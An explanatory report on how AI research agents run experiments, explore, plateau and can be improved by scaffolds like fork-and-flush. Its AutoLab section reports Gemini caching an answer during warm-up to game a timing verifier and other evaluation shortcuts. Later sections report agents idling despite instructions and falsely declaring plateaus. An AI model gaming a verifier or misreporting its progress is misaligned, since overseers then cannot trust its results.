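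The kind of mistake depended on the problem. When there were no indirect causes, uncontrolled tests accounted for 1% of errors and untested variables for 69%. With indirect causes, uncontrolled tests accounted for 44% and untested variables for 42%. When the number of variables rose from six to eighteen, the agent left an average of 8.5 unresolved, up from 4.6, but it judged the ones it did resolve about as well as before.

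Liu and colleagues then tried to improve the agents without changing the models.

| Change | Runs with exactly the right causes | Controlled experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 125 times the budget | from 17% to 78% | none below the largest budget, then in 15% of runs |
| Limit on the size of each purchase | from 21% to 64% | from 22% to 73% of runs |
| Written five-step procedure, three models | 87%, 73% and 40% afterwards | from none to between 2.7 and 4.5 per run |

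The agent spent the extra money on more tests of the same kind. As the budget grew, the share of errors from untested variables fell from 90% to zero, while the share from uncontrolled tests rose from 6% to 81%, although only 16 errors were left to classify at the largest budget. With four basic statistical tools, the agent did better than it had with 125 times the budget, at a fraction of the price, because the tools helped it make better use of cheap observations. Tools for checking causal conclusions made no difference, probably because the agent had few well-supported conclusions to check.

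The limit on purchases seems to work by choosing a sensible sample size for the agent. The number of individuals needed in each group is

n = 16σ² / δ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise and δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. With σ² = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, n is 6.4. Halving δ would quadruple it. The benchmark's problems typically required about 6.6 individuals, and agents did best with a limit of seven.

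Liu and colleagues argue that the written procedure gives models the behaviour of planning experiments but not the capability, since none of the three instructed models matched GPT-6 Astra, which ran controlled experiments unprompted and scored 100%. But two other models also ran them unprompted and scored only 60% and 53%, below two of the three instructed models. For most models, then, a scaffold with good instructions may matter more than whether the model thinks of controls by itself.

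All of this happens in a simplified world where effects are linear and the agent can see every relevant variable. A biologist would also know something about the variables beforehand. Such knowledge might help an agent pick better candidates, or it might lead the agent to skip the test.

### Exploration in Little Alchemy 2

A good test can also be one that opens up further possibilities. In the video game Little Alchemy 2, players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time to make new ones. Of 259,560 possible pairs, only 3,452 produce anything, so pairing elements at random soon stops working.

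*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025), a NeurIPS paper, compared five language models with 29,493 humans in a game where players collect elements. On average, o1 collected 177 elements, DeepSeek-R1 85, humans 42 and GPT-4o 35. The two LLaMA 3.1 models also collected fewer than the humans. The totals may partly reflect how long each player kept trying. The humans averaged about 159 attempts each, while one DeepSeek-R1 run had reached 48 elements by its 200th attempt and was still going. The game's recipes may also have been in the models' training data.

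Pan and colleagues used regression to estimate how two factors influenced each choice. The first was *uncertainty*, which they define as √(log T / (t + 1)), where T is the total number of attempts and t is how often the player has already used an element. It is higher for elements the player has used less often. The second was *empowerment*, or how many future combinations a choice is likely to make possible. For example, the element "human" leads to 83 new elements, and "alien" to only one. People weighed both factors, while the older models relied mostly on uncertainty.

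The researchers also varied temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At higher temperatures the larger models repeated fewer failed pairs, but most of the new pairs they tried failed too. Telling GPT-4o to try more varied combinations and check past attempts brought it to 43 elements, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement.

Pan and colleagues explain these premature choices by saying that the models "think too fast". A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model, they found that the signals for the eventual choice and for uncertainty were strongest in layers 1 and 2, while the signal for empowerment peaked in layer 72. They infer that the choice forms before an element's long-term value can influence it.

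This inference is weak because a signal in layer 1 that correlates with the choice doesn't show that the choice is final there. Every later layer still runs before the model produces a word. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying cause is unclear. The success of o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, fits their account, but those models were also trained differently.

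All five models are now old, and newer results are less one-sided. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), the best human players still beat the agents in unfamiliar games. After a disappointing attempt, people set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents, and agents repeated more of their earlier moves. The human figures come from the top three of 21 to 30 students per game, so they don't describe typical players. Agents did better where success depended on long sequences of actions or exact calculation. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded people thinking aloud while they played the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. Both people and agents often tested hypotheses, but people more often explored without a specific one in mind. That may be a sensible way to start when there are no explanations to choose between yet.

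### Are agents curious?

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current agents vary their actions without seeking out what they don't know. A language model's weights stay the same during a run, so the same text always gives the same probabilities for the next token. Raising the temperature, running best-of-N or searching a tree changes how software samples from those probabilities, and adding documents or past results changes the input. They argue that none of this updates the agent's model of its environment.

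They take their definition of curiosity from reinforcement learning. A curious agent predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions to improve them further, and keeps the improvement after the original observations have left its context. For open-ended work, they add a fifth condition, that the agent chooses for itself what to investigate.

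The emphasis on improvement matters because an agent that seeks surprise for its own sake can get stuck watching a television that shows random static, where every frame is unpredictable. Watching static has no expected information gain, since it looks the same whichever explanation is true.

A model arguably learns during a run, because its predictions improve as results accumulate in its context. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this could satisfy their first two conditions, but say it does not satisfy the other two, because the agent still chooses actions to complete its task and loses what it learned when the context runs out.

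With that concession, fixed weights are a weak argument. A program that plays 20 Questions by halving the list of animals is also a fixed function, yet each question depends on what the earlier answers left open. Amayuelas and colleagues even cite a system, WorldLLM, that meets their first four conditions without changing any weights. It keeps written hypotheses about its environment, revises them after each result, and chooses actions based on how badly the hypotheses predict what happens. How agents choose their tests remains an empirical question.

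Some of the evidence supports the critics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a much larger budget to run more uncontrolled tests, and higher temperatures in Little Alchemy 2 mostly produced new failures. In The Little Scientist, the agents' predicted score ranges didn't become more accurate over a run, although the second condition requires that they do. But random sampling is a poor explanation for how the better models in Causal Discovery Bench worked through the variables one at a time while holding the others fixed. It also doesn't easily explain GPT-5's results on "and" rules.

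Amayuelas and colleagues propose testing whether an agent prefers the most informative of several actions that are equally useful for its task. The experiments above can't show whether agents have this preference, because in all of them agents completed the task by gathering information. They do show that some models can seek information when they need it, which may be all that a scientist with a fixed question needs.

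The fifth condition is further from being met, since people chose the question in all these tests. Of the systems that Amayuelas and colleagues discuss, AutoDiscovery comes closest. It records how likely a language model rates a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and uses the size of the change to decide where to search next. Nobody gives it a research goal, but people still supply the datasets.

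## How reliable are long runs when the task has a score?

A research agent can set a record and still fail most of the time. Suppose an agent solves a task in 40% of its runs. In three independent runs, it has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.6³) but only a 6% chance of succeeding every time (0.4³). Reporting only the best of three runs therefore makes the agent look much more reliable than a single run usually is.

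Taking the best of several runs also makes agents look more alike. If one agent succeeds 90% of the time and another 40%, their chances of at least one success in three independent runs are 99.9% and about 78%. The gap between them shrinks from 50 percentage points to about 22.

The best score from three runs is still meaningful if a reliable verifier exists, because a user can pay for three runs and keep the best one. Without a verifier, the user may not know which run was best, so the average is a better guide.

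### Average and best scores on AutoLab

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models three times on each of AutoLab's 36 tasks, for a total of 756 runs. Every model used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and had to save its work after each iteration and keep a journal of its experiments.

| Model | Average of three runs | Best of three runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
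| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.790 | 0.051 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.682 | 0.757 | 0.075 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.772 | 0.109 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.750 | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.587 | 0.729 | 0.142 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 0.572 | 0.674 | 0.102 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.502 | 0.668 | 0.166 |

The gap between the top and bottom models is 0.237 on average scores but only 0.122 on the best of three runs. Li and colleagues conclude that reliability separates current models more than peak performance does. The gap narrows partly because taking the best score always helps an inconsistent agent more, but the results also show that the weaker models can often find good solutions. On the tasks about developing AI models, Kimi averaged 0.567, while its best runs averaged 0.806, close to Claude Opus 4.7's 0.833.

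In graphics processor programming, by contrast, extra attempts didn't help the weakest models catch up. The gap between the top and bottom models was 0.403 on average and 0.414 on the best of three attempts. The weakest models seem to have lacked ability as well as consistency.

Several runs of a cheaper model can also cost less and score higher than one run of a more expensive model. A GPT-5.5 run cost about $16.50 and a Claude Opus 4.7 run about $90, before discounts for repeated input. Three GPT-5.5 runs would cost about $50, and the best of them would score 0.772 on average, compared with 0.739 for a single Opus run.

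### Where runs gain and lose ground

Two runs can end with the same score for different reasons. Li and colleagues therefore calculate three more measures from the verifier's scores and the agent's logs, without using an AI model as a judge.

*Solution framing* measures how soon the agent finds a good solution. If hᵢ is the best score so far after round i, then

framing = ⅓ · (mean of h₁ to h₅ + mean of h₆ to h₁₀ + mean of h₁₁ to h₂₀)

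If a run ends early, its best score carries forward to round 20. An agent that scores 0.6 in the first round and never improves gets 0.6. An agent that scores nothing for ten rounds and 0.9 after that gets only 0.3, although its final solution is better. The name is a little misleading, since a good idea also gets a low score if the code has a bug.

*Execution* measures how often a round produces a working result. A valid result counts as 1 if the code built without errors, 0.85 after one failed build, and 0.5 after four or more. An invalid result counts as 0.

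*Feedback control* measures whether the agent keeps its gains and recovers from setbacks. Suppose its score falls from 0.8 to 0.4, recovers to 0.6 in the next round, and stays there. The agent has kept 75% of its best score and recovered half of what it lost, so its feedback control is (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. A slower recovery would give a lower value. If the score never falls, feedback control is just the share of its best score that the agent keeps.

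The models were all fairly good at execution, with scores from 0.880 to 0.967. They differed more in framing (0.473 to 0.612) and feedback control (0.772 to 0.928). What the agents found difficult also depended on the task. In graphics programming, they had trouble finding improvements but kept the ones they found. In AI model development, their code nearly always ran, but they often lost earlier gains.

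GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar final scores and the same framing score. GPT-5.5 scored higher on execution (0.958 against 0.889), and Gemini scored higher on feedback control (0.920 against 0.858). But Gemini averaged 2.5 scored rounds per run, compared with 10 for GPT-5.5, so its score had fewer chances to fall. When its score did fall, Gemini recovered less than GPT-5.5 did. Li and colleagues acknowledge that short runs can get a high feedback-control score without showing any ability to recover.

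Some of the unreliability looks easy to fix. DeepSeek's final submissions scored only about 80% of the best it had reached during the run, and a scaffold could save the best version. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 revise the scaffold for LongCat, and it added rules that included restoring the best verified version before finishing. The revised scaffold raised LongCat's average score by 0.12 on the three tasks used to develop it and by 0.06 on other software-speed tasks, but brought no clear gain on other kinds of tasks.

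### Does experience make an agent more reliable?

An agent halfway through a run should have an advantage over a new one. To test this, Li and colleagues continued runs from about the midpoint in two ways. In one, the agent kept its memory. In the other, a new agent received the same program without notes, history or code comments. They then compared the next solution from each.

Six of the seven models did better with their memory intact, with gains from 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat. Kimi did slightly worse, mainly because a few unfinished solutions scored zero. In a sorting task, GPT-5.5 had learned that one method scored poorly, but without its memory it tried that method again. These results are good evidence that agents use what they learn during a run, although some of the advantage may come from being familiar with the code. Memory sometimes hurt, because an agent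 kept acting on a wrong conclusion it had drawn earlier.

Lessons from one task were less dependable when applied to another. Each model wrote a short file of lessons from its best run on one task, then used it in new runs on related tasks. DeepSeek gained the most, 0.093 on average. Its lessons were about checking constraints, verifying results and undoing bad changes. Of its 57 runs without the lessons, 13 scored zero, and none did with them.

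Claude Opus 4.7 gained almost nothing on average. In one task it spent six rounds trying to reuse stored results, which had worked before, although nearly all the inputs were different. Gemini's average fell by 0.017. In a task that involved speeding up a calculation, it computed the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored answer during the timed test. Its best score on that task rose by 0.620, though the calculation was no faster.

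Cases like this make the best score from several runs harder to trust, because choosing the highest score also favours runs that exploit the verifier. Among the 252 best solutions, one for each model and task, 16 used shortcuts specific to the evaluation and only three counted as novel approaches. The largest group, with 111 solutions, combined several established techniques.

The novel solutions came from GLM, Kimi and LongCat rather than from the two models with the highest best-of-three scores. All three used familiar components in an unusual way. Kimi, for example, predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how the image was moving and then correcting the errors.

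Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the solutions first, and people then reviewed those it had labelled novel. This removes false claims of novelty but can miss novel solutions that the model labelled incorrectly. There was also no human comparison, and an engineer asked only for a faster program might also combine known techniques.

### Can agents beat published research?

AutoLab's weak starting programs leave plenty of room for ordinary improvements, but researchers usually have to beat a method that other experts have already worked on. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) uses the code from five papers that leading AI conferences highlighted in 2025, with each paper's new method removed. Agents had to beat the older methods that remained.

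An agent using GPT-5 had 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. It completed an average of 26.5% of the sub-tasks and beat the strongest older method in 1 of 15 runs (6.7%), with three runs on each task. With so few runs, the true rate of beating that method could plausibly be from under 1% to about 32%.

The successful run was on explaining a model's predictions from time-series data. Garikaparthi and colleagues report that it surpassed the published solution, which is true of one of the two main measures:

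| | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.448 | 0.573 |
| Published solution | 0.463 | 0.602 |
| Agent's best run | 0.589 | 0.525 |

Higher scores are better on both measures. The agent scored 31% higher than the older method on the first and 8% lower on the second. Garikaparthi and colleagues report the average, an 11.5% improvement. They found that the agent had devised a new method, different from the withheld one, and had kept careful track of its results.

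Most other runs were much worse. In a task where a model must learn new categories without forgetting old ones, the agent's accuracy averaged 31% over three runs. Its best run reached 80%, below the 87% reached by the older method in the starting code.

Agents could fail because they lack good ideas or because they can't make them work. To separate these causes, Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the central idea of the withheld method. On a task about processing materials-science text, the agent's score rose to 83% of the published result, from 49% in its best ordinary run, but it still didn't beat the older method. On a reinforcement-learning task, the agent understood the idea, but its data generator never produced any data, and it scored 71 against the published 4,102. The researchers conclude that execution limits the agent more than ideas do, although the first result suggests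 that a good idea can help a lot.

They also tried Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, with GPT-5.2-Codex. Both had larger budgets and showed similar weaknesses. In one Claude Code run, the training crashed and its log stopped changing at 12:57 p.m. The agent checked the log at least six times that evening and noticed that its timestamp hadn't changed, but decided that the output was probably delayed and kept waiting.

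In *InnovatorBench*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found similar problems on 20 tasks from language-model research. They set the scale so that a simple baseline scores about 0 and a reference solution based on the original paper scores about 80. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 24.0, GPT-5 12.0, GLM-4.5 11.9 and Kimi K2 5.4. Scores varied widely between tasks. GPT-5 scored 60 at building scaffolds but 0 at designing rewards and at generating additional training data.

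InnovatorBench also reports best scores, but these are the best of up to four submissions within a run. For Claude Sonnet 4, using the best submission raises the average only from 24.0 to 24.5. Choosing among versions from the same run may help much less than starting again, since later versions tend to keep the same early decisions.

One agent cancelled a ten-hour training job because progress seemed slow, even though the agent had 21 hours left. When Wu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 the reference method, its average score fell to 13.9. Its scores rose for designing loss functions and rewards, where finding a method is hard, but fell in the other categories. This was apparently because the agent made mistakes implementing the reference method, while its own simpler methods had worked.

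### The NanoGPT speedrun

Newer models have done far better in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model efficiently. In one version, contestants must reduce the small model's prediction error, or loss, to 3.28 in as few training steps as possible. They can change the optimizer (the rule for updating the model's parameters) and related settings such as the learning rate.

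In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect describes running two agents for about two weeks, one using GPT-5.5 and the other Claude Opus 4.7. They carried out about 10,000 training jobs, using about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 processors. The Claude agent got down to 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. These figures and the company's later ones below are self-reported, though it published its logs.

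The agents had a lot of help. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but also to enforce the rules, restart agents or move them away from a method they had focused on too much. The Claude agent repeatedly stopped to ask for directions despite instructions to continue, and in the first session it sat idle for about 22 hours. Both agents could read the human contestants' proposals. The Claude agent found one important part of its winning entry only because a restart by staff led it to check the latest proposals. When Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline.

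In August 2026 Prime Intellect tried again, this time without giving the agents internet access. The company's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models, with eight H200 processors per run. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry by then had a claimed result of 2,600 steps.

| Model | Best after 24 hours | Final best | Agent time |
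|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days |

Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the distance to the human record (564 of 690 steps). Luck in the final measurement is unlikely to explain this, because an agent claiming a record had to train the model eight times from fixed random seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859. Prime Intellect estimates that a program whose true average loss was exactly 3.28 would pass about once in a thousand attempts. That implies the loss of a single training job varies randomly by about 0.0013. An agent that tried 100 useless changes once each should therefore expect the luckiest one to look about 0.003 better than it is.

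However, the table shows selected runs. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models, compared them after about 24 hours, and continued the most promising. At that point, two runs of the same model with the same scaffold typically differed by about 54 steps, so the 35-step gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 after a day is well within normal variation. The final gap of 194 steps comes from one run of each model, and the Fable run lasted three times as long as the Opus run. Prime Intellect reports that these two models lead the others whichever way it equalises the budget, but we can't tell from this experiment how often a new Fable run would reach 2,726 steps.

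The human record is also a best result rather than a typical one. On another version of the contest, which aims to minimise training time, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 successive records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. A typical contestant working alone for nine days might not get close to the record either. A fair comparison would give individual people the same starting code, processors and time as the agents.

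Results on this kind of task also depend heavily on the setup. In NanoGPT-Bench, a test by the company Intology that Prime Intellect cites, agents had about 2.7 days and no internet access, and they recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

Prime Intellect found that almost all the models had similar ideas, and that the better ones ran better experiments. Weaker models rejected an idea after one bad result, or blamed the idea when their own code had crashed. Grok 4.5 lost a useful technique twice because of bugs in its code. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. When single changes stopped helping, Claude Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that made results worse separately but better together. The compact layer in the classifier example similarly needed other changes to work.

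The better agents also checked how noisy their measurements were. The instructions gave a noise figure that was slightly too high. In 62 of roughly 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42 runs, the agent also found that repeating a job with the same seed changed the loss a little, but much less than changing the seed did. It could therefore detect smaller improvements without more training by comparing two programs on the same seed. This doesn't prove that measuring noise caused the better results, since stronger models may be more likely both to measure it and to score well.

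None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect says it can't tell whether the contest or the models are responsible.

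## Why do long runs stop improving?

A *plateau* is a long stretch of a run in which the best result does not improve. The agent may have little left to gain, or it may be stuck while much better solutions are within reach. An image classifier that is right 97% of the time, for example, can gain only three more points. Both cases look the same on a graph of one run's scores. To tell them apart, researchers need another run that gets further on the same task, or a change to the scaffold that makes the stalled run improve again.

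### Ten weeks on one classifier

The ten-week run that Safdar and Saadeldin supervised at University College Dublin left a detailed record of several plateaus. The agent was designing a vision transformer, a network that usually works by comparing different parts of a picture. Safdar and Saadeldin ruled out those comparisons and let the network compare only its channels, the different features it computes across the whole picture. Most published advice is about the usual design, so the agent couldn't simply copy an existing one. It tested roughly 100 hypotheses, using about 2,400 hours of graphics-processor time.

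The work had three phases, which used increasingly difficult sets of pictures. The researchers changed the agent's tools partway through the first phase, so they split that phase in two.

| Phase | Pictures | Hypotheses | Share accepted | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 42 | 36% | 95.10% |
| 1b | CIFAR-10, with access to the literature | 21 | 38% | 96.59% |
| 2 | CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 32 | 32% | 83.37% |
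| 3 | ImageNet-1K (1,000 categories) | 18 | 11% | 77.91% |

The agent's first hypothesis was to add a feedforward layer, which processes the result of each comparison. Accuracy rose from 69.67% to 91.08%, a gain of 21.41 points, or about 80% of the 26.92 points the agent eventually gained on CIFAR-10. But feedforward layers are a standard part of transformers, and the log records the change as a configuration setting, so the agent switched on an option that the code already contained. The gain was probably large more because the starting network was weak than because the agent was insightful. The later changes added only 5.51 points, but they cut the error rate from 8.92% to 3.41%, removing more than 60% of the remaining errors.

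Progress then slowed sharply. Four of the first six hypotheses succeeded, with gains averaging 5.71 points. Five of the next seven succeeded, with gains averaging 0.32 points. Only six of the last 29 hypotheses in phase 1 succeeded, with gains averaging 0.17 points. The smallest accepted gain was 0.01 points, equivalent to classifying one more picture correctly in CIFAR-10's standard test set of 10,000. The researchers did not budget for repeating every accepted test with new random seeds, so some of these late gains are probably luck.

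The first plateau ended when Safdar and Saadeldin gave the agent access to the literature, allowed it to change the network's code, and required it to cite a source for each hypothesis or declare that it had none. The share of hypotheses that changed code rather than settings rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy rose by another 1.49 points. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how much the literature contributed, because they made all the changes together. Perhaps the agent had used up the useful settings, and permission to edit code would have been enough.

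The agent also kept settings that had helped earlier but no longer did. On CIFAR-10, it gained 0.68 points by turning off two methods that blend training pictures. It kept them off for CIFAR-100, where turning blending back on gained 0.77 points. The agent rechecked such decisions only after the researchers told it to retune its training at the new scale.

The agent also became more cautious. Whenever a prominent, bold idea failed, it made only small changes for several turns, even though its instructions allowed another bold attempt. In phases 2 and 3 it always built on the current best network, never an earlier design, however long it had been stuck.

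Phase 3 is the clearest example. The agent adapted a published method for simplifying the channel comparisons and gained 0.26 points. It then tried five variations on that method, and all failed. Meanwhile, it called in its notes for a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but kept proposing more variations. When it finally tried a different kind of operation, that failed too, and the researchers ended the project.

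All this evidence comes from one run by one agent on one problem. Nobody gave a human researcher the same task and budget, so we don't know whether a person would have got stuck in the same places.

### Is the keep-or-discard rule to blame?

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's timidity to the keep-or-discard rule they imposed. An agent under this rule misses combinations of changes and can't develop several designs side by side or return to an old one. They argue that any agent following the rule would therefore look greedy, regardless of how it might behave without it. They attribute the rest to the model, mainly its caution after bold changes fail and its reliance on well-known papers.

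Part of this argument is true by definition, because a keep-or-discard rule is a greedy search. But the rule doesn't limit the size of a change. The agent could have proposed an entirely new kind of layer, and the rule would have kept it if it scored higher. The agent was told to try bold structural ideas in phase 3, but it still stayed close to its last success. So the rule explains why the agent never went back to an old design, but not why its new proposals were so similar.

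The researchers' main evidence has a similar problem. After they altered the agent's tools and instructions, it changed code much more often, although the model was the same. But the keep-or-discard rule was also the same, so the result shows that an agent's working conditions matter a great deal, not that the rule caused the plateau.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents that used the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor, so they differed mainly in how they searched. Each agent did three runs on each of 18 machine-learning tasks, with 100 experiments per run. The score was the improvement on unseen test data, as a share of the distance between the worst and best possible results.

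A greedy agent based on Karpathy's autoresearch averaged 0.192, almost the same as the best tree search, which averaged 0.193. The other four agents, including another tree search, averaged between 0.132 and 0.178. If greedy rules were the main reason for plateaus, the greedy agent should have done much worse.

The greedy agent's rank depended on the type of task, however. It ranked first on tasks where small edits often helped, but near the bottom where they rarely did. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts with greedy search and branches out from several of its best programs when progress stalls. It averaged 0.208, which is promising, but the lead is small, and they designed and tested the agent on the same 18 tasks. They also divided the tasks into the two groups after seeing the results.

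The number of distinct kinds of solution in a run had almost no correlation with its final score (0.01). The distance a run moved from its starting program had a weak positive correlation with the score (0.12). The best two agents explored only a few directions but went far in each.

### Idea basins

Comparing runs by identical agents gives stronger evidence that agents stall too soon. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, gave eight identical agents the same programming problem. Each had to write a program that moves around a 20 × 20 grid and visits 40 squares in a fixed order, using as few actions as possible. Their final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100, and considerable extra computing didn't close the gaps. The agent stuck at 68.3 still had room to improve, since an identical agent reached 100.

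Cai and colleagues suspected that each agent had settled on a different idea and spent the rest of its run refining it. To check, they took up to 51 submissions from each run and had a language model describe what each program does, leaving out names, comments and formatting so that programs wouldn't seem alike just because of how an agent had written them. The model then read the descriptions three at a time and ranked the pairs by similarity. Software used these rankings to draw a two-dimensional map, trying to place program A closer to B than to C if the model had judged A to be more like B.

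The researchers withheld a fifth of the judgements to test the map. Across five tasks, it predicted 85% of them correctly. Random guessing would get 50% right, and a simple rule that treats programs from the same run as more alike got 56%. A second mapping method got 83%.

On most of the maps, each run's submissions stayed in one area, even late in the run. Cai and colleagues call these areas *idea basins*, by analogy with a ball that rolls into the nearest valley even though there may be a deeper one over the next ridge. An agent that improves its program in small steps may similarly end up with a very good version of its first idea. For the small image classifier from the start of the report, one run might spend days trimming ordinary layers, while another starts with a compact type of layer and trims that.

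The map predicted 85% of the language model's judgements, so it summarizes them well, but the judgements themselves may be wrong. The same model wrote the descriptions and compared them, so the comparisons would miss anything important that the descriptions left out. The software that draws boundaries between basins will divide almost any set of points into groups. On a factory-scheduling task, the basins overlapped heavily and runs moved freely between them, so Cai and colleagues make no claims about basins for that task. The pattern was much clearer on AHC014, a puzzle about drawing rectangles on a grid, where the two best runs were in one basin and all the others were in another.

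### Branch the run and clear the history

Cai and colleagues propose a simple remedy, which they call *fork-and-flush*. Forking means splitting a run into several branches, and flushing means clearing the chat history. Their main schedule works like this:

1. Four agents start from nothing, and each spends about 6% of the total budget. The one with the highest score becomes the leader.
2. The leader continues alone until the run has used a third of its budget.
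3. The scaffold makes four copies of the leader's files and starts an agent on each copy with an empty chat history. Each of these agents also spends about 6% of the budget.
4. The agent with the highest score becomes the new leader, and the scaffold discards the other three branches.
5. The scaffold branches the run again when it has used two thirds of the budget, and the final leader spends whatever is left.

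The new agents inherit all the programs and notes, but not the conversation that produced them. They have to work out from the files what their predecessor was doing, so they may come to see the work differently.

Under this schedule, fork-and-flush uses about 54% of the budget on branches it later discards. That leaves 46% for the line of work that leads to the final answer, compared with only 25% under best-of-4. Fork-and-flush is therefore a compromise between trying several ideas and developing one in depth.

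Cai and colleagues compared the three approaches on 13 tasks with equal budgets, mostly using GPT-5.6-terra. The table gives the average final score on some of the tasks. Higher scores are better, but each task has its own scale.

| Task | Single run | Best-of-4 | Fork-and-flush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid route with 40 stops | 84.26 | 88.88 | 92.79 |
| Drawing rectangles (AHC014) | 23.71 | 20.66 | 57.46 |
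| Packing irregular shapes | 88.56 | 90.73 | 94.41 |
| Placing network relays | 72.59 | 72.74 | 72.81 |
| Small CIFAR classifier | 0.429 | 0.560 | 0.572 |
| Code-breaking | 155.3 | 141.1 | 144.6 |
| Average of 13 tasks, rescaled | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The last row uses scores rescaled so that each task's worst run counts as 0 and its best run as 1. Fork-and-flush scores 66% higher than a single run on this scale, but that doesn't mean its solutions are 66% better. A gain of 0.22 points on the relay task has a large effect on the average because all the runs on that task scored almost the same. The rescaled figure does show consistency across tasks, and fork-and-flush had the highest average score on 12 of the 13. The budgets were equal only in model use and didn't count the time that agents' own programs and training jobs took.

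To separate the effects of branching and clearing, the researchers tried each alone on 11 of the tasks:

| | Chat history kept | Chat history cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One line of work | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Four branches | 0.57 | 0.71 |

Each change helped on average, and together they helped by about the sum of their separate effects. Branching was more dependable, beating a single run on 10 of the 11 tasks, while clearing the history without branching did so on only six. Much of the average gain from clearing came from two tasks. On one of them, another contest problem, clearing alone scored 160.8, well above fork-and-flush at 129.7. Without branches to choose between, the run continues from the new agent's work even if that agent misunderstands the files or picks a worse idea.

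Code-breaking, in which agents had to recover the secrets behind 200 encrypted puzzles, was the exception among the 13 tasks. A single uninterrupted run solved about 155 on average, fork-and-flush about 145 and best-of-4 about 141. Branching alone and clearing alone also did worse than a single run. One likely reason is that single runs varied little, with a standard deviation of only 2.4 puzzles, so extra branches used up budget without much chance of finding a better approach. The puzzles also come from ten families, and an agent that solves one family can keep that result while it works on the next, which favors long, steady effort.

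In a side experiment that supports the point about variation, Cai and colleagues gave three smaller models logic problems of adjustable difficulty. Runs of the same model differed most when the model's performance was about halfway between random guessing and a strong conventional solver. All the runs succeeded on easy problems and failed in much the same way on very hard ones. Branching should therefore help most on tasks at the edge of what a model can do, which is where researchers are most likely to want help.

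### Does the chat history hold agents back?

A language model reads its earlier conversation before it writes anything new, so an agent may become anchored to its own past reasoning. Shortening that conversation doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this. The agents in Cai and colleagues' single runs periodically replaced their full history with a summary, but they still stayed in their basins.

Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested anchoring more directly in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*. They let agents work on the rectangle puzzle until progress stalled, then continued from that point in two ways. Some agents kept their history, including the conversation and all earlier programs, while others were replaced by new agents that received only the best program so far. A single agent improved its score by 1.6% when it kept its history and by 4.5% when it started afresh. For a team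 of four agents that could see each other's programs, the gains were 1.4% and 9.2%. Starting afresh also cost just over half as much, because the model had less text to reread. Each condition was repeated only three times, and the team's gains varied widely.

The logs show that agents made smaller edits as a run went on. At the start, they typically edited about 100 lines at a time, but after a few dollars' worth of work, a single agent was editing only a few. In the first ten attempts after the stall, new agents edited a median of 40 lines, compared with six for agents that continued.

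Agents also gave up too early. On a task about speeding up a program for a simulated processor, agents working alone ended 532 of 763 turns without submitting anything, and in nearly all of those turns they declared that they had reached a plateau. One wrote that it had "reached the practical limit" at 1,710 clock cycles. It later got down to 1,644, and a team of agents that started afresh several times reached 1,077. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) reports 960 on the same task with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5. Another agent spent eleven turns working out the details of a promising idea without submitting anything, then decided not to try it because it seemed too complex and risky.

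These results make it hard to argue that the stalled agents had run out of possible improvements, but they don't prove that anchoring was the cause. A long context can make a model less effective regardless of its content. The new agents also received the full instructions again, while the continuing ones got a short reminder each turn. A better control would be an agent given an equally long history from an unrelated task, to test whether its edits shrink as much.

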